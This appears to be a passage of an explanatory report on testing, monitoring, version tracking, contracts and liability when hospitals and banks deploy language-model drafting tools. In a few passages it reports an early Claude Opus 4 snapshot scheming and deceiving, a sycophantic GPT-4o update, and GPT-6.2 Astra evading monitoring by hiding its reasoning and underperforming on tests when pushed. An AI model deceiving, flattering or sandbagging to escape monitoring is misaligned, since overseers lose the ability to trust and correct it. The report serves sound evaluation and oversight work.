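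Expert time is expensive, so the hospital may want a language model to do some of the grading. It should first check that grader against the experts, but simple agreement is a bad measure. Suppose the experts find severe errors in six of 300 drafts. A grader that passes every draft agrees with them 98% of the time but catches none of the errors. The hospital should instead put known errors into, say, 50 drafts and count how many the grader finds. A grader that does well on this test may still miss kinds of error nobody thought to plant.

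### Three hundred discharge summaries

If experts grade 300 randomly chosen drafts and find no severe errors, the true rate of severe errors could still be about 1%. If the rate is p, the chance that n drafts contain no severe errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 drafts that is 1%, so the hospital can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

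For a hospital group that writes 50,000 summaries a year, 1% means 500 severe errors:

| Clean drafts in the test | Highest rate the test can't rule out | Severe errors in 50,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Verifying a supplier's claim of fewer than one severe error in 10,000 drafts takes about 30,000 drafts with no severe errors. If each draft takes 20 minutes to grade, one expert would need 100 hours to grade 300 drafts and 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work, to grade 30,000. Few hospitals will do that much grading, and a supplier making the claim should be able to show where its 30,000 cases came from.

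The limit rises quickly once errors appear. One severe error in 300 cases is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%, and three errors with up to 2.6%. The limit is also higher for small groups of patients. If only 30 of the 300 patients needed an interpreter, finding no severe errors among them is compatible with a rate of up to 10%.

These figures also affect the choice of pass mark. A tool with a true severe-error rate of only 0.1% would fail a rule of "no severe errors in 300 drafts" about a quarter of the time. If the rule instead allowed up to three severe errors in 775 drafts, the tool would pass 99% of the time, and a pass would still support the conclusion that the rate is below about 1%. This test is fairer, but the hospital would have to grade another 475 drafts.

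All this assumes that the test cases resemble future ones. If all 300 came from the heart ward, the hospital would learn little about how the tool performs for its cancer patients. Grading 300 cases is still well worth doing, because it would almost certainly reveal a fault that caused a severe error in one summary out of 50.

Doctors will also check each draft. If the severe error rate is 1% and doctors catch 70% of the 500 severe errors a year, about 150 will remain. The 70% is an assumption, and the hospital should measure it. It could plant one error in each of 50 practice drafts and count how many the doctors catch. If they caught 35, or 70%, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Even if the severe error rate is exactly 1%, about 85 to 215 severe errors a year could then remain in the summaries.

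### Five hundred credit memos

Our bank already has a drafting tool and wants to know whether a new model is better than the old one. It runs both on the same 500 loan files, and credit officers mark each memo right or wrong against a list of key figures and covenants:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 382 | 30 |
| New model wrong | 18 | 70 |

The new model got 412 memos right and the old one 400, a gain of 12, or 2.4 percentage points. As with the paired loan applications, the evidence comes only from the 48 memos on which the two models had different results. If b is the number that only the new model got right, c the number that only the old one got right, and n the total, the 95% interval for the gain is

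(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 30, 18 and 500, this gives 2.4 ± 2.7 points, or about −0.3 to 5.1. The interval includes zero, so the bank hasn't established that the new model is better. It also hasn't shown that the two are equally good, because the interval includes a gain of five points, which would be worth having.

Using the same files for both models reduced the margin of error to 2.7 points. It would have been nearly five if the bank had given each model its own 500 files and got the same scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 2.4 points, the bank would need about 1,300 files, assuming the models disagree equally often in the larger set. Those files should come from different borrowers, because five memos about one company are likely to share the same mistake.

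Before paying for another 800 files, somebody should read the 18 memos that only the old model got right. If the new model made small rounding errors in them, the bank might reasonably switch anyway. If it missed three broken covenants that the old model had found, the bank should keep the old model for now, regardless of the average score.

### Approval rates

If the tool affects who gets a loan, the bank should compare approval rates between groups. If it approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from another, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the common warning line of 0.8. That line comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines, under which a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally a sign that something needs investigating.

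A ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove that the tool discriminates. The two groups may differ in income or debt, and the bank may have had the same ratio before it introduced the tool. The ratio could also be partly due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.98. Even with 1,000 in each group, it runs from 0.69 to 0.82, so the true ratio could be above or below the 0.8 threshold.

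A ratio above 0.8 does not prove the tool is fair, either. If the bank approves 90% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.94, but the bank refuses the first group two and a half times as often. The bank should look at refusals as well as approvals, compare applicants with similar finances, and run the paired tests in which only the applicant's group changes. It should also compare the ratio with the ratio from before it adopted the tool. A drop from 0.9 to 0.75 after launch is a strong reason to stop and investigate, especially if the mix of applicants has stayed the same.

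### Silent run and limited start

A test on old records can't show how the product behaves when connected to the hospital's live systems. Laboratory results may arrive after the tool has written its draft, or the connection may drop some notes. A silent run can reveal such problems before they affect anyone. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explains that the evidence comes from comparing the logged output with what happened or with another suitable reference. For a summary, the best reference is probably the patient's record, along with the doctor's own letter.

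*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital imaging software that requires a silent run before any model's output reaches clinicians. The software logs the input, output, time and model version for every result. Our hospital should require the same log, because without the version it can't tell which model produced an error.

The hospital also needs to decide in advance what to do if the silent output reveals a mistake in a real patient's care. If the unseen draft lists an allergy that the doctor's letter omits, somebody has to tell the doctor, even though the run is then no longer completely silent.

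All this is easiest to do before staff depend on a tool. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model already relied on sepsis alerts, so they could not run both versions silently. They switched to the new version and kept the old one running in the background for comparison.

A silent run doesn't test how doctors will treat the drafts, since they never see them. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for introducing medical AI in stages, therefore argues that a good silent run does not by itself justify going live. Before each new stage, it calls for acceptance criteria, named clinical and technical owners, and a way to switch back.

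The first live stage can cover two or three wards. If more wards want the tool than the hospital can support at once, it can draw lots for the starting order. This arrangement, called a stepped-wedge design, lets the hospital compare wards that have the tool with those still waiting. It costs little more than an ordinary rollout and gives much better evidence than asking the first users whether they like the tool.

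### How well people catch the errors

Human review is the main safeguard in both of our examples. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. But BMJ (2026) points out that this requires people who are already short of time and attention to supervise software as well.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment published in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then reduced its accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

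The researchers also tried a popular remedy, making people form their own view before they see the AI's answer, but it didn't help. In the final stage, the physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

This was a laboratory task on a single skill, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and real tools rarely fail so completely. Checking a summary also differs from judging a heart sound because the reviewer can look things up in the record, if there is time. A reviewer can see an invented drug in the draft, but nothing there shows that a drug has been left out, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

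Neely doubts that credit officers would do better than the physicians. They might, since they have figures to check and sometimes days to do it, but no experiment on bank analysts appears to be public. Our bank could run its own by planting mistakes in 50 practice memos. The results would show which kinds of error people miss. The bank could then ask reviewers to check for those errors, and give them a link from each figure to its source page in the accounts.

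Reviewers are unlikely to keep checking everything equally carefully for long. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), a paper about AI coaching between therapy sessions, warns that occasional unplanned review will probably miss important failures, while reviewing every message causes fatigue and new mistakes. Our hospital has to review every summary because each one goes to another doctor, but a second person can thoroughly check a small random sample, which also shows how good the first review was.

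### Monitoring after launch

The evidence on what hospitals do after launch is mixed. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live, but the 12 studies can't establish this, because a research team may finish its paper at launch and leave later monitoring to the hospital. In the national survey, 58% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored all or most of their models, which suggests that oversight often continues in some form.

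Performance can also change without any obvious cause. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over its first 19 weeks in use. The same review describes a voice-based system that got answers to 94% of its questions about daily activities but to fewer than 10% of those about treatment. A hospital that tracked only the overall response rate might not have noticed how few of the treatment questions were answered.

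For the summary tool, the easiest information to collect is how much doctors change each draft, but it is hard to interpret. If doctors edit less in June than in March, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them closely. A monthly audit can help distinguish the two. Two experts could check 50 randomly chosen summaries against the records, looking at both the AI's draft and the version the doctor signed.

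Auditing fifty drafts a month is enough to notice a sharp rise in severe errors but not a gradual one. If the severe error rate jumped to 5%, the audit would find at least one such error 92% of the time. If it rose from 1% to 2%, the chance of finding one would only go from 39% to 64%, so the hospital couldn't tell from a single month that the rate had changed. It should therefore combine results over several months and collect complaints from the family doctors who receive the summaries and notice when something is missing.

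The hospital should decide in advance when it will suspend, retest or retire a tool. *Clinical Harness* recommends fixed triggers for these decisions. One trigger might be two severe errors in a month's audit. Another might be a change of model version, which calls for retesting.

Somebody must also have the authority to act on a trigger. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) quotes Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical device safety, asking "Who has the authority?" A clinician can ignore a single draft, but a hospital also needs to know who can switch the tool off for a whole unit, including outside normal hours, and who decides when it is safe to switch back on. Schabacker also questioned how much nominal human review protects patients, since a hospital cannot tell from a clinician's quick glance at an X-ray how many serious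 errors reviewers catch.

ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time, and in November it was looking for US hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable. ECRI's network for reporting problems with medical devices now also accepts reports about AI, and some have started to arrive. The FDA work concerns devices, so it probably won't cover our summary tool, but a hospital could still use the methods once ECRI publishes them.

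### Institutions that can't afford this

A rural hospital with 1,500 discharges a year needs as many test cases as a large hospital group to show that the error rate is below 1%. If two experts each grade 300 drafts at 20 minutes per draft, they spend 200 hours in total, and the hospital may have only a handful of doctors. In the national survey, Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to test their predictive tools for accuracy and bias. UPMC's respondents named limited resources, lack of time and a shortage of specialists as the main barriers to using AI at all.

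Institutions can test lower-risk tools less. *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that the health system sorts every request for an AI tool by risk before evaluating it. A small hospital could approve a scheduling tool after a brief check and save its doctors' time for testing the summary tool.

Hospitals that use the same product could also share the work. If ten of them graded 100 drafts each and all 1,000 were clean, the average error rate across the group would be below about 0.3%, which no hospital could have shown with its own 100 drafts. They wouldn't need to exchange patient records. In the study of Epic's second sepsis model, each health system ran the same analysis on its own patients and shared only the results.

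The same study shows why a shared test isn't enough. The model's accuracy and the best alert threshold differed considerably between the four systems, partly because their patients differed. Even if all 100 of a hospital's drafts are clean, its error rate could still be 3%, so a hospital with an unusual connection to its record system could have a serious problem that doesn't show in the average. Every hospital therefore still needs to read its own share of the results, and one that joins later should grade at least 50 drafts of its own. Fifty clean drafts rule out only error rates above about 6%, but a sample of that size is enough to catch a badly broken connection.

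Small banks could do much the same. They are often reluctant to share any borrower information with competitors, but they could agree on a common list of severe errors and a grading method, run the test privately, and send only the counts to a trade association. The supplier could also organise this, since it knows which banks use the product, but the banks should choose the cases and control the results.

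A small institution that can't run a proper test of its own or take part in a shared one can still wait. If a larger hospital with similar patients has tested the same product and is willing to share its results, a six-month delay may do very little harm. Meanwhile, the small institution's doctors would keep writing discharge summaries themselves, which takes them longer but adds no new kind of error.

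## Matching test dates to the version in use

If a hospital waits six months for another hospital's results, its supplier may have replaced the model by then, and the results would describe the old version. Before relying on any test, a deployer should record the test date and the snapshot tested, and compare that snapshot with the one it plans to use.

### A timeline for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Customers could use it the same day through Anthropic or three large cloud companies, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). In this timeline, "not public" means nobody seems to have published the date.

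| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Not public | Outside testers first get access |
| 23 September | METR records its observations on an early snapshot |
| Not public | Anthropic finishes the version it will sell |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases the model and its card; METR publishes its summary |
| By 10 November | Artificial Analysis, a benchmark company, publishes a general score |
| By 19 November | Vals AI lists an independent finance score; the date of the test is not public |
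| Not public | First hospital or other health customer |
| Not public | First bank or insurer |
| None by early December | First independent clinical result |

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, to see how far it could automate AI research. It made its observations 47 days before the release. By November METR had also published a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and its summary refers readers to that assessment. Someone who read only the model card on release day got METR's September view, although the fuller assessment had been public for four days.

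The early users Franzen quotes work at Vercel and Datadog, both software companies. A bank could have started using Fable 5.2 on the first day. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* had a score for it within ten days, which is quick for an independent result.

OpenAI opened its latest release, GPT-6.2 Astra, to enterprise customers and software developers on 17 November, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. A bank that began comparing models on the day Fable 5.2 came out had another candidate to consider eight days later.

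### Testers with an earlier snapshot

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a well-known case of a mismatch between the tested and released versions of a model. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic knew that the snapshot was too willing to follow harmful instructions and reduced the problem before release. Both organisations expected the changes to deal with many of the worst behaviours, but Anthropic acknowledged in the model card that it had not repeated Apollo's exact experiments on the final model.

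Buyers therefore had an alarming outside test result for a model they couldn't buy, while most of the tests of the model they could buy were Anthropic's own. A reassuring result can also mislead, because training that continues after the test may introduce a new fault.

Labelling has improved since then. METR's summary of Mythos 5.2 gives the date of its observations and a name for the snapshot, "Model 3 Early", so a reader can at least see the mismatch. But some comparisons still involve models that a bank can't get. In June, METR found that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview on 38 hard software tasks. Anthropic had decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, so a bank can't use this result to estimate how much it would gain by replacing its current model.

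A deployer that relies on an outside test should ask the developer what it changed after the test and whether anyone reran the test on the final version. If the developer won't answer, the deployer should treat the result as evidence about a similar, earlier version of the model, not the version in use.

### Late and corrected model cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card for it until 16 April. Google had called the first release experimental, but it began selling access to a preview before the card came out. The card was short, and a fuller technical report followed in June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That explanation was little help to the companies buying GPT-4.1 to build products. In May, OpenAI published a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1.

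Developers now usually publish a model's card when they release the model, as they did for Gemini 4 Argon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. These cards can still be incomplete. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover the Pro version.

The first edition of a card may also be wrong. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June 2026 and noted two days later that the card had described only the initial version of one set of safeguards. It made more corrections on 25 June, including to the wording on risk. OpenAI corrected the GPT-6 Astra card 6 and 19 days after release. A hospital that saves the card on the first day should therefore check the change log about a month later, preferably before it signs anything.

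### Updates after release

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI later said it could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company started restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI thought a likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

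Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the quantitative results looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates. It also planned an early testing phase that users could join.

Our bank might miss a similar problem, because a model can get every figure right and still lean towards the loan officer's opinion. To test for this, the bank could run the same borrower's file twice, once with an enthusiastic note from the loan officer and once with a sceptical one. If the memo's assessment of the borrower changes, the bank has found a fault that its list of key figures and covenants would not reveal.

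### Faults in the service

A model can also get worse when the developer hasn't changed it. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that run its models. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that could read longer texts. The share of requests affected rose from 0.8% when the fault began on 5 August to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a bug in software for one type of chip, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

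Anthropic's own tests missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The company promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints.

A hospital can run a small check by sending the same 50 test cases through the product every week. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests independently, the chance that it affects at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. If it affects 16% of requests, it is almost certain to affect at least one. The chance of noticing the fault is lower, since an affected request may still produce a decent draft. The check would probably catch a serious fault but miss a mild one.

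The clearest case from 2026 is Claude Fable 5. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, three days after the release, because of a US export-control directive. The model returned in July, and many users thought it had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a 2026 post on the developer blog paddo, reports that an outside benchmark company needed only a day to find that the model was unchanged and that a safeguard was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

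Anthropic was more open about this with the next version, publishing scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side in September. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

Outside scores vary in how they treat these substitutions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score for the model with its default fallback on. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's published result on another test excludes nine tasks where a fallback model was used. A deployer should look for a score that handles fallbacks the way its own product does.

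### How long the evidence takes

These are some real intervals for outside access, clinical research and new releases:

| Interval | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access before release | METR with Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days |
| Outside access before release | METR with Opus 5.5 | 10 business days |
| Product launch to publication | Triage test of ChatGPT Health | Under 2 months |
| First cases to publication | Groningen discharge summaries | 12 months |
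| First cases to publication | Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model | About 30 months |
| One release to the next | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 84 days |
| One release to the next | Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 69 days |
| One release to the next | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days |

In two weeks, METR can run a few demanding tasks on a model like Mythos 5.1 (it used five tasks for Opus 5.5), but a tester can't follow patients after they leave hospital, even if the tester knows medicine and has the records ready.

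Dividing the length of a study by the time between releases, and rounding down, gives an estimate of how many newer models will exist when the study comes out. If a 14-month study starts on release day and the developer releases a new model every three months, new models arrive in months 3, 6, 9 and 12. The study then appears after four newer releases and a month before the fifth.

The three intervals between releases in the table average 76 days. At that pace, five newer versions would come out during the same study. A real study would start later, because a supplier first has to build the model into a product. If that took two months, six newer versions would be out by the time the study ended.

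These figures cover only one line of models from each developer. Anthropic also released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, bringing its total to at least five models between 9 June and 9 November. It recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable for most coding and knowledge work, and Opus 5.5 costs half as much. The supplier of our hospital's summary tool might well choose it, in which case a study of Fable would be about the wrong model from the start.

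Grading the 300 drafts in a hospital's own test takes 100 hours, or ten weeks for one expert working ten hours a week. New releases come just under eleven weeks apart on average. A hospital that ran the full test on every release would be grading almost all the time, so it has to decide which releases to skip.

Researchers can shorten the delay by preparing test cases and scoring rules before a model comes out, and a hospital can reuse its own list of severe errors. But a study that tracks whether patients are readmitted or borrowers repay still has to wait for those outcomes.

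### Waiting, staying or starting small

Suppose a hospital group already uses a tested summary tool and its supplier offers a new model. The group writes 12,500 summaries every three months, and 1% of the old model's drafts contain a severe error. The new model's true rate might be 0.5% or 1.5%, but nobody knows which. These are the expected numbers of drafts with severe errors over three months, before doctors check them:

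| Choice | If the new model's rate is 0.5% | If it is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 125 | 125 |
| Switch completely | 62 | 188 |
| Use the new model for 10% of summaries | 119 | 131 |

If the new model is better, keeping the old one for three months means about 62 more drafts with severe errors, so waiting is not automatically the cautious choice. A limited start loses most of the benefit of a better model, but it avoids most of the harm if the new model turns out to be worse.

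A limited start also won't reveal which column the hospital is in. Experts would have to grade about 4,700 drafts from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. A limited start can still reveal a gross fault in time to stop before the other wards are affected.

The hospital must therefore rely partly on other evidence about the two models. A known weakness in the old model is a good reason to switch sooner. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions on a computer. Both improvements matter most if a bank's tool can act on what it reads.

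But a new model is rarely better in every respect. In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. A bank that reads the model's reasoning to spot problems would lose some of that protection by upgrading.

Staying with an older model makes most sense when the deployer has tested it on its own cases. A large body of published research on the older model is a weaker reason to stay, since few of those studies will be about discharge summaries or credit memos. Staying can also cost more. When Fable 5.2 came out, it cost 20% less per token (the small unit of text that developers charge for) than Fable 5.1.

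A hospital with no tool mainly loses time by waiting. If its doctors write 12,500 summaries in three months and a tool would save them five minutes on each, a three-month delay would lose them about 1,000 hours. Once the hospital has completed its own test and a silent run, starting on two or three wards will generally be better than waiting for a published study of a model that may soon be unavailable.

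### Fixed snapshots and retirement

Developers often sell a model under one name that refers to a fixed snapshot and another that refers to the latest version. The model behind the second name can change overnight, so a hospital should insist on a fixed snapshot. The name alone may not show whether it refers to one. Fable 5.2's identifier, claude-fable-5-2, contains no date, so the supplier should confirm in writing that the model behind it won't change.

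A fixed snapshot keeps only the model constant. As Fable 5 showed, the developer can still change the safeguards, the fallback model or the servers, so the contract should require notice of those changes too.

Developers also retire snapshots. Anthropic says it will retire Fable 5.2 no sooner than 9 November 2027. A hospital that spends five months on integration and testing and goes live in April 2027 can count on about seven months of use. A 14-month study that began on release day would come out in January 2028, possibly after the model had been retired.

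Notice periods vary, and a deployer should check the current terms before it signs. These are examples from 2025:

| Company | Notice in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days before retiring a publicly released model |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud | At least 60 days for generally available models |
| Amazon's Bedrock cloud | At least six months before a model's end date |
| OpenAI | Three months for the preview of GPT-4.5 sold to software developers |

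ChatGPT users had less protection from sudden model withdrawals than companies that used the models through the API. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then brought it back for paying users after they complained. The notice period for API models may not cover a bank whose staff use a chat app.

Sixty days' notice is too short for our hospital's ten-week test. The hospital could ask its supplier for 120 days, which would cover the test, a month of limited use and a little time to fix problems. If the supplier can't promise that, the hospital should start testing a replacement well before the earliest retirement date instead of waiting for the notice.

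### When to test again

In a full retest, the deployer repeats the blind comparison on new cases, then does a silent run and a limited start. For a partial retest, the deployer can keep about 100 cases, including the difficult ones, with the drafts from the approved version. It runs these cases through the changed product, and experts read only the drafts that differ in substance from the earlier ones.

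No regulator covered here lays down a schedule for this. A reasonable starting point would be:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New model or snapshot | Full |
| New use, such as writing to patients as well as doctors | Full, for that use |
| New group of patients or borrowers | Full, on cases from that group |
| New source of documents or a new search method | Full if it changes most drafts, otherwise partial |
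| New instructions to the model | Partial |
| Different effort setting | Partial |
| New safeguard or fallback model | Partial, plus a count of how often the fallback writes the draft |
| New cloud host or record-system update | Partial, plus a short silent run |
| No announced change | The weekly 50 cases |

A severe error of a new kind in a partial retest should lead to a full retest. There should also be a full retest if the fallback model writes more than an occasional draft, because the hospital is then using two models and has tested only one.

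Effort settings are easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same when they change. Franzen reports that on one coding test, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort, where it scored worse than at the setting just below. Artificial Analysis ran its general tests at maximum effort, and the average task took 44 minutes. A doctor waiting for a discharge summary needs a faster setting, and the supplier might lower the effort further to save money.

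Small changes can also add up. If a supplier adjusts its instructions every month, each version may be much like the last, but the sixth may differ a lot from the one the hospital approved. Each partial retest should therefore compare the new drafts with drafts from the last fully tested version.

The bank should also keep a second model ready, fully tested and then partly retested every few months, because it can't run a ten-week test during a suspension like Fable 5's.

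## Establishing who answers for harm

Suppose our hospital's tool drafts a discharge summary that lists a blood thinner the ward doctors had stopped after a stomach bleed. A doctor signs it, the patient's family doctor renews the prescription, and two weeks later the patient has another serious bleed. The patient could blame the doctor who signed, the hospital, the supplier or the developer. Who is liable depends on local law, on the contracts between the three organisations, and often on who had tested what, and when.

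### The developers' terms

Developers' published terms leave nearly all responsibility for the output with the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must judge whether the output suits their use and whether a person should review it. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise accuracy. It will defend customers against third-party claims only if they concern intellectual property, so a hospital would get help if a summary infringed a copyright but not if an error in the summary led to a patient's injury.

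The terms also cap each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. Suppose a supplier paid Anthropic $40,000 in those 12 months and owes $1 million for our patient's injury. Even if the supplier showed that Anthropic was at fault, it could generally recover no more than $40,000. The patient never agreed to these terms, so the cap mainly affects how the companies divide the cost.

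OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI nevertheless sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. Users of that product must verify its information, must not rely mainly on its output, and must not use it to analyse medical images. These limits closely resemble the conditions that keep decision-support software outside the FDA's device rules. A hospital that used the product to read scans would break its contract and would probably be using an unapproved device. The terms describe OpenAI's financial product as informational only and make customers responsible for whatever its agents do, including payments.

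A healthcare addendum that OpenAI used in November 2024, and may since have replaced, required customers to test the service's accuracy in their own use cases. American regulators don't require this local validation for a summary tool. The addendum raised the liability cap to the greater of $1 million or three times the year's payments, but said OpenAI was not liable for any diagnosis or treatment that patients received.

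Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) banned use in clinical practice. Those terms may have changed, so a supplier that builds on Gemini should show the hospital which terms now apply. Early access can bring extra limits. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow only evaluation and testing unless Google permits more in writing, and OpenAI gives no warranty for beta services.

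### Human review in the usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still requires qualified human review and disclosure of AI use for certain high-risk recommendations. These include stopping or adjusting a medication and assessing someone's creditworthiness for a loan. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy.

Anthropic excludes internal drafting and summarising from these rules, so they probably don't cover our hospital's tool as long as it only restates what the doctors decided. They would apply if the supplier added a feature that suggests doses. The bank's memos about companies probably aren't covered either, but an assessment of a director who guarantees the loan might be.

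These policies change. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing output, but the current version does not include that limit. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so a bank that read the policy on release day needed to read it again that week.

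OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes medical, credit or insurance actions without human review. They also ban "unsolicited safety testing" but allow evaluation and benchmarking, so blind grading of drafts should be fine. If our bank wants to hide hostile instructions in a test file to see whether the model follows them, it should get written permission first.

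### Terms to negotiate

Some customers get better terms. A version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers gives them a refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for. OpenAI's May 2025 online agreement had no such clause. It also required a company that built an application on OpenAI's models to cover OpenAI's costs if somebody sued over that application. If our patient had sued OpenAI while those terms applied, the supplier might have had to pay OpenAI's costs. A newer agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, so suppliers should check whether it still contains this requirement.

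A small hospital is unlikely to change a developer's terms, but its own contract is usually with the supplier, which can promise more than the developer does:

| Subject | Example of a published term | What the hospital could request |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | OpenAI, May 2025: notice if an update materially reduces functionality | 120 days' notice of a new model, and notice of new instructions, safeguards or fallbacks |
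| Test results | OpenAI, May 2025: the service will materially match its documentation | Results for this task, with the snapshot, date, number of cases and severe errors |
| Audit | OpenAI, May 2025: a copy of its security audit reports, at most once a year | Logs and instructions after a severe error, and the right to bring in an outside tester |
| Indemnity | Anthropic: intellectual property claims only | Cover for injury claims that a fault in the product causes |
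| Liability cap | Anthropic: 12 months' fees | A fixed sum large enough for a plausible injury claim, with proof of insurance |

Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer that received notice of a reduction had five business days to decide whether to leave, which is much too short for a retest. The hospital should also ask the supplier to put its accuracy claims in the contract. If a salesperson promises fewer than one severe error in 10,000 summaries but the supplier won't put that in writing, the hospital has reason to doubt the claim.

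### Negligence and hindsight

Our patient's main claim against the hospital would probably be negligence. In American and English law, the patient has to show that the hospital took less care than it reasonably should have and that this caused the injury. The court considers what a careful hospital would have known and done at the time.

An English case from 1954, *Roe v Minister of Health*, shows why the date matters. Two patients were paralysed in 1947 after spinal injections. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and the court concluded that the disinfectant had seeped in through invisible cracks. Doctors did not generally know of this danger until 1951, and the court refused to judge the hospital by later knowledge. By the same reasoning, a clinical study published in 2028 can't show that our hospital was careless in 2027.

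Ignorance is a defence only if it was reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible because radios were cheap and useful, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A hospital therefore can't rely entirely on the defence that other hospitals don't test their summary tools.

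The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $20,000 test lowers the chance of a $1 million injury by five percentage points, it saves an expected $50,000, and skipping it is hard to defend. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but lawyers on both sides can argue using the same reasoning.

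### One injury with three test histories

Assume that the hospital starts using the tool on 5 April 2027 and the patient's second bleed is on 10 May.

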